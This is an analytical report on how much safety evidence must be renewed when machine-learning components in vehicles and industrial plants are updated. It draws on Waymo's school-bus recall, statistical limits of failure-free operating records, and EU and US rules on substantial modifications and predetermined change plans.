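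A week after Waymo corrected the software in its cars, the regulator did not know it had done so. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether a suitable fix existed and whether the company planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, so the recall recorded a correction that was already in the cars.

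### What the record says about the first test

The defect report describes Waymo's testing of the correction as "successful validation". It does not state which situations Waymo tested, how many runs it made, which types of bus it used or what counted as a pass. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the test was too narrow or whether a thorough test missed the remaining errors.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district in Texas lent Waymo seven buses from different makers in early December. Waymo tested two cars with them for four hours in the district's car park. It described its work with the district as collecting data on various light patterns and conditions (Fox 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Waymo may well have tested with other buses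 before November, but it evidently still wanted more data on how the district's buses signal. The district's transport director counted another two or three violations after the test.

NHTSA could demand the missing details. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to describe every relevant test and simulation, with its results and the criteria used, and every relevant design change since March 2020. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It would need that figure to compare the rate of violations before and after the update.

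### The violations after the update

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. On 20 November, Austin ISD sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listing 19 violations by its cars since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars ran the old software until 17 November.

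Later events are stronger evidence. A Reuters report in the AI Incident Database describes a violation on 1 December. Two more followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, and by mid-January the district's count had reached 24. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another violation on 25 March.

The November correction could hardly have removed the cause of the event of 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop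 arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In the November software, waiting for a school bus took priority over not blocking it. That did not help a car that had false information about the bus. To find this error, Waymo would have had to test the whole arrangement, including the assistant, the question and the picture on the assistant's screen.

The violations may also have had different causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour it corrected, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven of these had another cause or led to no citation.

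### Did the correction fail?

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo had finished the update.

This shows that the problem continued, but the update may still have reduced it. Suppose Waymo's cars in one city commit 1.5 violations a week, the average in Austin's letter, for the nine weeks before an update, or about 14 in total. If the update cuts the weekly rate by two-thirds, the cars still commit about 18 violations in the next 35 school weeks, so most of the violations occur after the update.

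The public figures are not enough to make this calculation for the real fleet. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. If correct, this would be a real improvement, though citations depend on whether a bus has a camera and whether someone reviews the recording.

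Waymo also points to its general safety record, claiming 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A low crash rate is important, but it can't show whether a particular error is gone. According to Waymo's report, the school-bus error caused no collisions, so removing it would not have changed the crash rate.

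A maker can plan a simple check in advance. At 1.5 violations a week, the probability of seeing none in two school weeks by chance, with no real improvement, is

$$e^{-1.5 \times 2} \approx 5\%$$

Two school weeks without a violation would thus have been fairly good evidence that the correction had helped, but would not have shown that the error was gone. Austin would have needed about 108 school weeks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 36-week school year. Several cities together could collect that evidence sooner if their buses had cameras and the cars ran the same software.

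### Was a learned model at fault?

None of the four defect reports in the table establishes that a trained model caused the error. The cause field is empty or marked as not reported in all four, although some explain the cause elsewhere.

| Recall | What the defect report indicates | Is a learned model at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Controls may not prevent misuse | Not alleged |
| School buses | A changed prediction method set off an existing function | Possible, but Waymo does not say whether the method was trained |
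| Flooded roads | The car detected the water but did not stop | Open, and recognition was not the main problem |
| Freeway roadworks | The car failed to recognise the roadworks or gave other hazards priority | Possible for recognition, open for the priorities |

Developers commonly use trained models for prediction and recognition, so learned components may well have contributed to the school-bus and roadworks errors. But a hand-written rule that weighs one hazard against another can cause the same errors. It is unclear from the reports whether Waymo retrained a model, changed a rule or did both. The reports are therefore good evidence about correcting complete driving systems but much weaker evidence about retraining.

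In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis, an advanced stage of investigation, into an estimated 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, the more extensive assistance system. The agency suspects that FSD does not detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and so does not warn the driver properly. It listed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones. The petitioner submitted links to three videos, and NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. Such speeding could result from a misread sign, missing information about school hours or a planner that fails to apply the correct limit.

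In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used federal filings to identify three more fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly in use. They note that redactions limit what the public can learn from these records. A system being switched on does not show that it caused the crash, and outsiders may never learn whether it did.

### Why plants have no comparable record

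Public evidence about failed models in industrial plants is thin. The guidance from CISA and its partners warns of such failures but names no plants, and Yokogawa's account of the Fadhili gas plant describes savings but not errors. This report has no industrial case comparable to the school-bus case, which includes a dated software release, a count of errors and a record of what happened after the correction.

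Differences in reporting explain much of this. A US vehicle maker must report a safety defect even if nobody has exploited it or been hurt. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports only of attacks and severe security incidents, not of a bearing fault missed because of drift, and these reports go to authorities, not directly to the public. Accident rules may apply if a worker is injured or a dangerous substance escapes, but not if the separate vibration trip stops the pump in time and the only losses are a damaged bearing and the cost of repair.

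Plants also have fewer outside witnesses. Austin's school district could contradict Waymo because it had its own cameras on public roads. Inside a plant, the operator and the supplier usually hold all the recordings and may want to keep them confidential. A supplier with ten customers can inform each of them privately, whereas a correction to thousands of robotaxis attracts regulators and reporters.

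Local tuning also makes the cases harder to compare. If each plant has adjusted its classifier to its own pumps, ten missed faults at ten plants may look like ten unrelated problems, even if the supplier's original training data caused them all.

The lack of public cases is poor evidence that machine-learning components in plants are reliable. An operator's contract should require the supplier to disclose errors found at other plants and to report whether those errors continued after its fix.

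## How much evidence must be renewed after a model update?

A maker that retrains a model must renew all the evidence about the model's outputs but can usually keep the evidence about the parts around it. The hardest evidence to renew is a long record of operation without failures. A maker that updates its model every two months may never complete such a record for any version, so it matters how much the record of earlier versions still counts as evidence for the new one.

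### Impact analysis for programs and for models

Under IEC 61508, engineers who change safety-related software must first carry out an impact analysis. They work out which parts the change affects and verify those parts again. At the higher integrity levels, they may have to revalidate the complete system.

This works well for a conventional pump shutdown. If an engineer shortens the power cut-off delay from two seconds to one, they can find and retest every routine that uses the timer. The routine that reads the sensor does not use the timer, so its old test results still apply.

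The effects of retraining cannot be traced in this way, because any changed weight may contribute to any output. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that nobody can do a fine-grained impact analysis of retraining, so developers must revalidate the whole learned system each time. That conclusion is right for the model's outputs but too broad for the rest of the product. The table applies this distinction to a pump controller that receives new weights for the same network, with no change to its code.

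| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Login, logging and network protection | Still valid |
| Signature and integrity checks | Valid once engineers confirm that they cover the new file |
| Response time and memory use | Valid after a short check, since the network does the same number of calculations |
| False-alarm and missed-fault rates | Repeat in full for each type of pump |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs, including any proofs | Repeat in full |
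| Analysis of the training data | Extend to the added recordings |
| Setting for each pump | Determine again from normal recordings |
| Tests of the separate vibration trip | Still valid |
| Record of failure-free operation | Starts again at zero, unless the supplier can justify using the old record |

### Why the operating record runs out of time

By the same calculation as for the safety integrity levels, $n$ hours without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$ per hour. To show a rate below one failure in a million hours, a maker needs about 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day collects 30,000 hours a day and reaches 3 million in 100 days. If the maker installs a new model every 60 days and the count restarts with each version, each version collects only 1.8 million hours. Even if no failures occur,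 those hours show only that the rate is at most about 1.7 failures per million hours.

The fleet would need 5,000 vehicles to finish in 60 days, while a small operator with 300 would need 1,000 days. A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours, which would take the fleet of 3,000 vehicles 158 days. Even a model whose true failure rate is half the permitted one has only a 22% chance ($e^{-1.5}$) of running 3 million hours without a failure.

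The calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and do not make one another more likely, that every vehicle runs the same version with the same settings, that the driving is typical of all seasons, and that someone notices every failure.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept a constant failure rate as an approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. They think it may also hold roughly during small updates if a conventional safety system around the model largely determines how often the whole vehicle fails. They assume the rate has changed after thorough retraining.

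IEC 61508 gives some weight to operating records. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) describes an informative annex under which software built for SIL 1 can qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful use. However, the annex covers existing software, and a retrained model is effectively new software.

### Counting the old version's record

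Assessors often either accept the old record in full or discard it, but conservative Bayesian inference lets them give it partial weight. The assessor states a few beliefs and how strongly they hold them, such as "I am 90% confident that the old version meets its design goal". Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable result, so the assessor does not add optimistic assumptions by accident.

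Zhao and colleagues first applied this to a single version. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

For an update, the assessor also needs a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the old version's failure rate is at or below the design goal $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the assessor has to rule out for the new version. After $a$ failure-free hours with the old version and $b$ with the new one, the guaranteed confidence in the new version is approximately

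$$C = \frac{(\phi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon(a+b)}}{(\phi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon(a+b)} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-p(a+b)} + (1-\phi)\,e^{-pb}}$$

The last term represents the possibility that the new version is worse. It contains $b$ but not $a$, so no amount of driving with the old version can reduce it.

The next table applies the formula to the fleet of 3,000. The old version has driven for 60 days without a failure, the target is one failure in a million hours, and the assessor is 90% confident that the old version achieves one in 100 million hours.

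| Doubt that the new version is at least as safe | Failure-free days the new version still needs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 20% | 60 |

In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles. The new version then needs about 19 million more miles if the assessor has 1% doubt that it is no worse than the old one, but about 170 million with 20% doubt. Gathering those 170 million miles takes the whole interval until the next update, and the total is more than the old version needed. This apparent paradox arises because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in the old version's design, but can extend that confidence to the new version only through the belief that it is no worse. An assessor with equally good direct grounds for confidence in the new version could do better by assessing it from scratch.

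With this method, the difficulty therefore lies in justifying $\phi$. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example where an assessor can do so. The same car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no worse. There, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replaced about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer situations, the winter record raised confidence in the target from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further winter driving added almost nothing.

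They kept the software fixed and left updates to future work. Updates are harder because an assessor can measure how often it rains but has no comparable outside measure of whether new weights are worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the stricter view that data from earlier versions of learned software probably can't be reused, because nobody can explain the models well enough. This is a good default when the only argument is that average accuracy has improved, but it is too strict if the maker has strong evidence from directly comparing the two versions.

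Old records also have to be detailed enough to be reused. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, an assessor cannot tell a needless intervention from a missed danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A useful log includes the software version, the driving conditions and the type of each failure.

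### Comparing the versions directly

A regression suite is a stored set of cases that the new version must pass. The $3/n$ limit applies here too. If the new recogniser correctly reads all of 30,000 randomly chosen signs that the old one read correctly, its rate of new errors on such signs is below one in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At ten signs an hour, that could still mean a new error every 1,000 hours. To show fewer than one new error per million hours, the maker would need to test about 30 million such signs without finding one.

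A test suite of realistic size can thus expose a serious regression but cannot replace the operating record. Even this limited use requires that the labels be correct and the signs represent what cars encounter. The maker must also keep the signs out of training and not use them to choose between candidate models, because a model chosen that way may have passed partly by luck.

**Simulation.** A simulator can quickly put the new version through millions of situations. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and about 20 million on roads. Simulated miles count as evidence only if the simulator produces the same failures as the road. The maker can check this for the old version, which has a road record, but the new version may be affected by details of the simulated images that did not affect the old one. Blakely's 2026 comparison of plant detectors shows the risk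 of relying on simulation, since neural detectors that did well on a simulated plant missed most disturbances on a real one.

Hours in shadow mode, when the new model runs but its outputs control nothing, can add to that model's record. If the fleet of 3,000 runs each new model in shadow mode for 60 days and then actively for 60, that model accumulates 3.6 million hours, enough for the target of one failure in a million hours.

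The hours an updated model spends running silently, without control, count as evidence only if it would have received the same inputs in control. This is nearly true for a sign recogniser that only warns the driver, but less so for one that sets the speed, because a change in speed changes what the camera records. Someone also has to determine the correct answers. Checking only the signs on which the old and new versions disagree finds new errors but misses those both versions make.

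If the new model would have braked but the old one did not, the recording shows whether braking was necessary. If the old model braked, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not, for example by simulation. Salako and Muhammad note that the result then depends on the simulation model.

### Safety cases that track changes

A maker can also organise its safety case so that an update does not require reviewing every claim. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, attach searchable tags to the argument and express each piece of evidence as a measured value or a logical formula. After a change, a query finds the evidence that no longer holds. Their example is camera-based emergency braking for a driverless factory vehicle. If the factory dimmed its lights, a query could pick out the claims that depend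 on lighting.

After retraining, the same query would select every result that depends on the weights. This would save little testing but make an outdated result harder to overlook. Results the query does not select remain usable only if the tags are complete and the unchanged parts do not depend on the model.

A modular safety case depends on its modules being independent. If the plant chose the pump's vibration trip as though there were no classifier, the safety case still holds after a bad update. But if the plant relied on the classifier to catch 85% of faults early, it has to measure that figure again after the update.

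Security changes need the same tracing. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) links security conditions to types of safety requirement, so that safety engineers can see which requirements a change violates without analysing the security problem themselves. Its case study includes these links but not the complete safety and security arguments, and it uses a deliberately simple model.

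### When an update counts as a new product

EU law generally requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, a modification to a high-risk AI system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the AI Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The Machinery Regulation contains a similar concept.

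CERRE treats routine retraining on the same kind of data as ambiguous, because performance can shift between groups even when the purpose stays the same. An example would be retraining a waterworks' pump classifier on recent recordings from the same pumps, where the groups would be types of pump. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

Under the Act, providers benefit from planning changes in advance. *Recital 128*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, exempts changes in systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined the changes in advance and an assessment covered them. A frozen model does not learn in use, so its provider must rely on the general words "foreseen or planned". In both cases, a promise of "regular improvements" would be a poor basis for an exemption because nobody can assess it.

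Even a planned update can disrupt other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one model's risk score influences anaesthesia advice and the alarm thresholds of two other systems. Recalibrating the first model improves its accuracy but changes what a "high-risk" score means, so the other systems may receive inputs outside the range they were tested on. Updating a vehicle's sign recogniser can cause the same problem if the planner uses its confidence scores. The maker then has to retest the planner, although nobody changed it.

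Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects that a substantial modification does not affect. For a retrained model, the impact analysis identifies those aspects. The maker can reuse the login test results but hardly any accuracy results.

The rules can also discourage improvement. Slaughter and May point out in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A provider with an old but lawful classifier might therefore postpone a useful redesign to keep the exemption.

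### Approving a change plan in advance

US medical-device regulation is more developed on this point. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

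A plan for the sign recogniser could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights for the same network, trained on more images of sign types already approved |
| Excluded change | New sign types, a different camera, or control of the car's speed |
| Tests | A protected set of signs for each country and weather condition, then 60 days of silent operation |
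| Passing score | A maximum rate of reading limits as higher than they are, for every condition separately |
| If a test fails | No release, and a report to the authority |

The plan's main advantage is that the authority and the maker agree on the passing score before either knows the result, so the maker cannot choose a test to suit a finished model. The plan is also more specific than the audit of a maker's general processes that the Netherlands has proposed for vehicles.

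A plan must limit the total change across updates as well as the change in each one. If it allows every update to raise the missed-fault rate by half a percentage point, ten updates could raise it by five points. The maker should therefore compare each version with both the previous one and the one the authority first assessed. A plan also covers only foreseen changes. A new type of sticker attack may require different training methods or an extra sensor, and the maker would then need a new approval for an urgent fix.

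Medical practice applies only partly to industrial plants and vehicles. A plant may use a pump classifier for decades on equipment that the supplier never tested, and a driverless car and other road users react to each other. Authorities could start with functions that have an independent safeguard, because a flaw in the plan would do less harm there.

### Security patches that cannot wait

A security patch loses value with every day of delay, but safety revalidation can take months. The conflict is mild if the patch doesn't change the model's weights. If the supplier repairs a library and the pump classifier still gives identical raw scores on stored recordings, the old accuracy results remain good evidence. Small rounding differences in the scores need further checking.

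The conflict is serious if the weakness lies in the model and the remedy is retraining. A rough calculation can help the supplier choose between waiting for full revalidation and releasing an update after brief tests. Suppose an attack is likely to cause one dangerous event a month across all customers, and full revalidation takes three months. Waiting would allow about three events. If the early update has a 10% chance of a regression that causes five events before the supplier withdraws it, releasing it would cause 0.5 events on average. But if the attack is difficult enough to cause only one event in 20 months, waiting would allow 0.15 events on average and is the better choice.

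Such estimates are uncertain, and the plant or carmaker can often avoid the choice by disabling the function until the new model passes its tests.

The Cyber Resilience Act favours quick patches, because a security update does not normally count as a substantial modification. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 applies this even to updates that restrict a function to remove a vulnerability, but not, for example, to a fix that moves local processing to the supplier's own cloud service. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance adds that updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces reachable from outside may also count as substantial modifications.

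Planning for later features also helps. The Commission describes a monitoring system sold with its automatic control features switched off. If the first risk assessment covered those features, including an operator override and safe states, the manufacturer can activate them later without this counting as a substantial modification. A pump supplier could prepare for an automatic motor stop in the same way.

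However, the Cyber Resilience Act's test concerns cybersecurity risk, so a retrained classifier that misses more bearing faults could be treated as an ordinary security update. The supplier has to assess the effect on safety separately.

### Keeping a security certificate valid

When a plant installs a patch, it may replace a certified version that has a known flaw with a safer version that the certificate does not cover. A contract or policy that requires certified versions can therefore keep the plant using the flawed one.

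Under Common Criteria, the older certification scheme, the supplier submits an impact analysis of the update to the certification body. If the body accepts the change as minor, it adds the new version to the certificate. A major change needs a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidance, an outside assessor should concentrate on the changed parts after a substantial modification and may reuse documents and test results for the rest.

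Whether new model weights count as a minor change depends on what was certified. A component certificate under IEC 62443 covers logins, integrity checks and recovery, which new weights hardly affect. If a certificate sets a limit on the model's errors under attack, as in the SESIP proposal, the laboratory would have to repeat its attacks and should add new ones, because new weights directly affect those errors.

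Some evidence needs renewing even without an update. The law firm Orrick reports that the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to review whether new threats require different regular tests, rather than just repeat the same ones. Certificates issued under other EU laws remain valid only for the cybersecurity risks those laws covered.

The final guidance also makes it easier to improve old equipment. The Commission's draft required a manufacturer that substantially modified a product sold before December 2027 to make it comply with the whole Act. According to Orrick, the final version no longer requires the entire product to comply. A supplier can therefore add a better classifier to an old controller without necessarily producing new evidence for every other part.

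### Fast updates or strict revalidation?

The case for fast updates is that each day of testing leaves a known error in every unit running the old version. Strict revalidation also favours large companies, since a fleet of 300 vehicles cannot collect 3 million hours quickly enough to be useful. And if every update requires extensive testing, makers will combine many changes into a few large releases, which makes it harder to find the cause of a new error.

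The case for strict revalidation is that a maker correcting a known error may introduce others it does not know about. A routine software release caused Waymo's cars to begin passing stopped school buses, and the later correction did not end the violations. Reusing old evidence also depends on the belief that the new version is no worse, and a maker under pressure has an interest in believing that.

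The case for strict revalidation is stronger where the model itself performs the safety function, as in a driverless car that reads temporary speed limits. In such cases, the maker should restrict the function first and restore it only after renewing the evidence. A fast update after a regression test is reasonable for a classifier backed by an adequate independent trip, because a bad version would cost the plant money but not undermine the safety case.

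Staged release can narrow the gap between the two. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which the maker starts with limited operation and expands it only as the failure-free record grows. At each stage, a conservative calculation gives the probability of completing the next period without failure. The first few vehicles still carry an unmeasured risk, so the maker should give them extra protection, such as a trained safety driver or a lower top speed.
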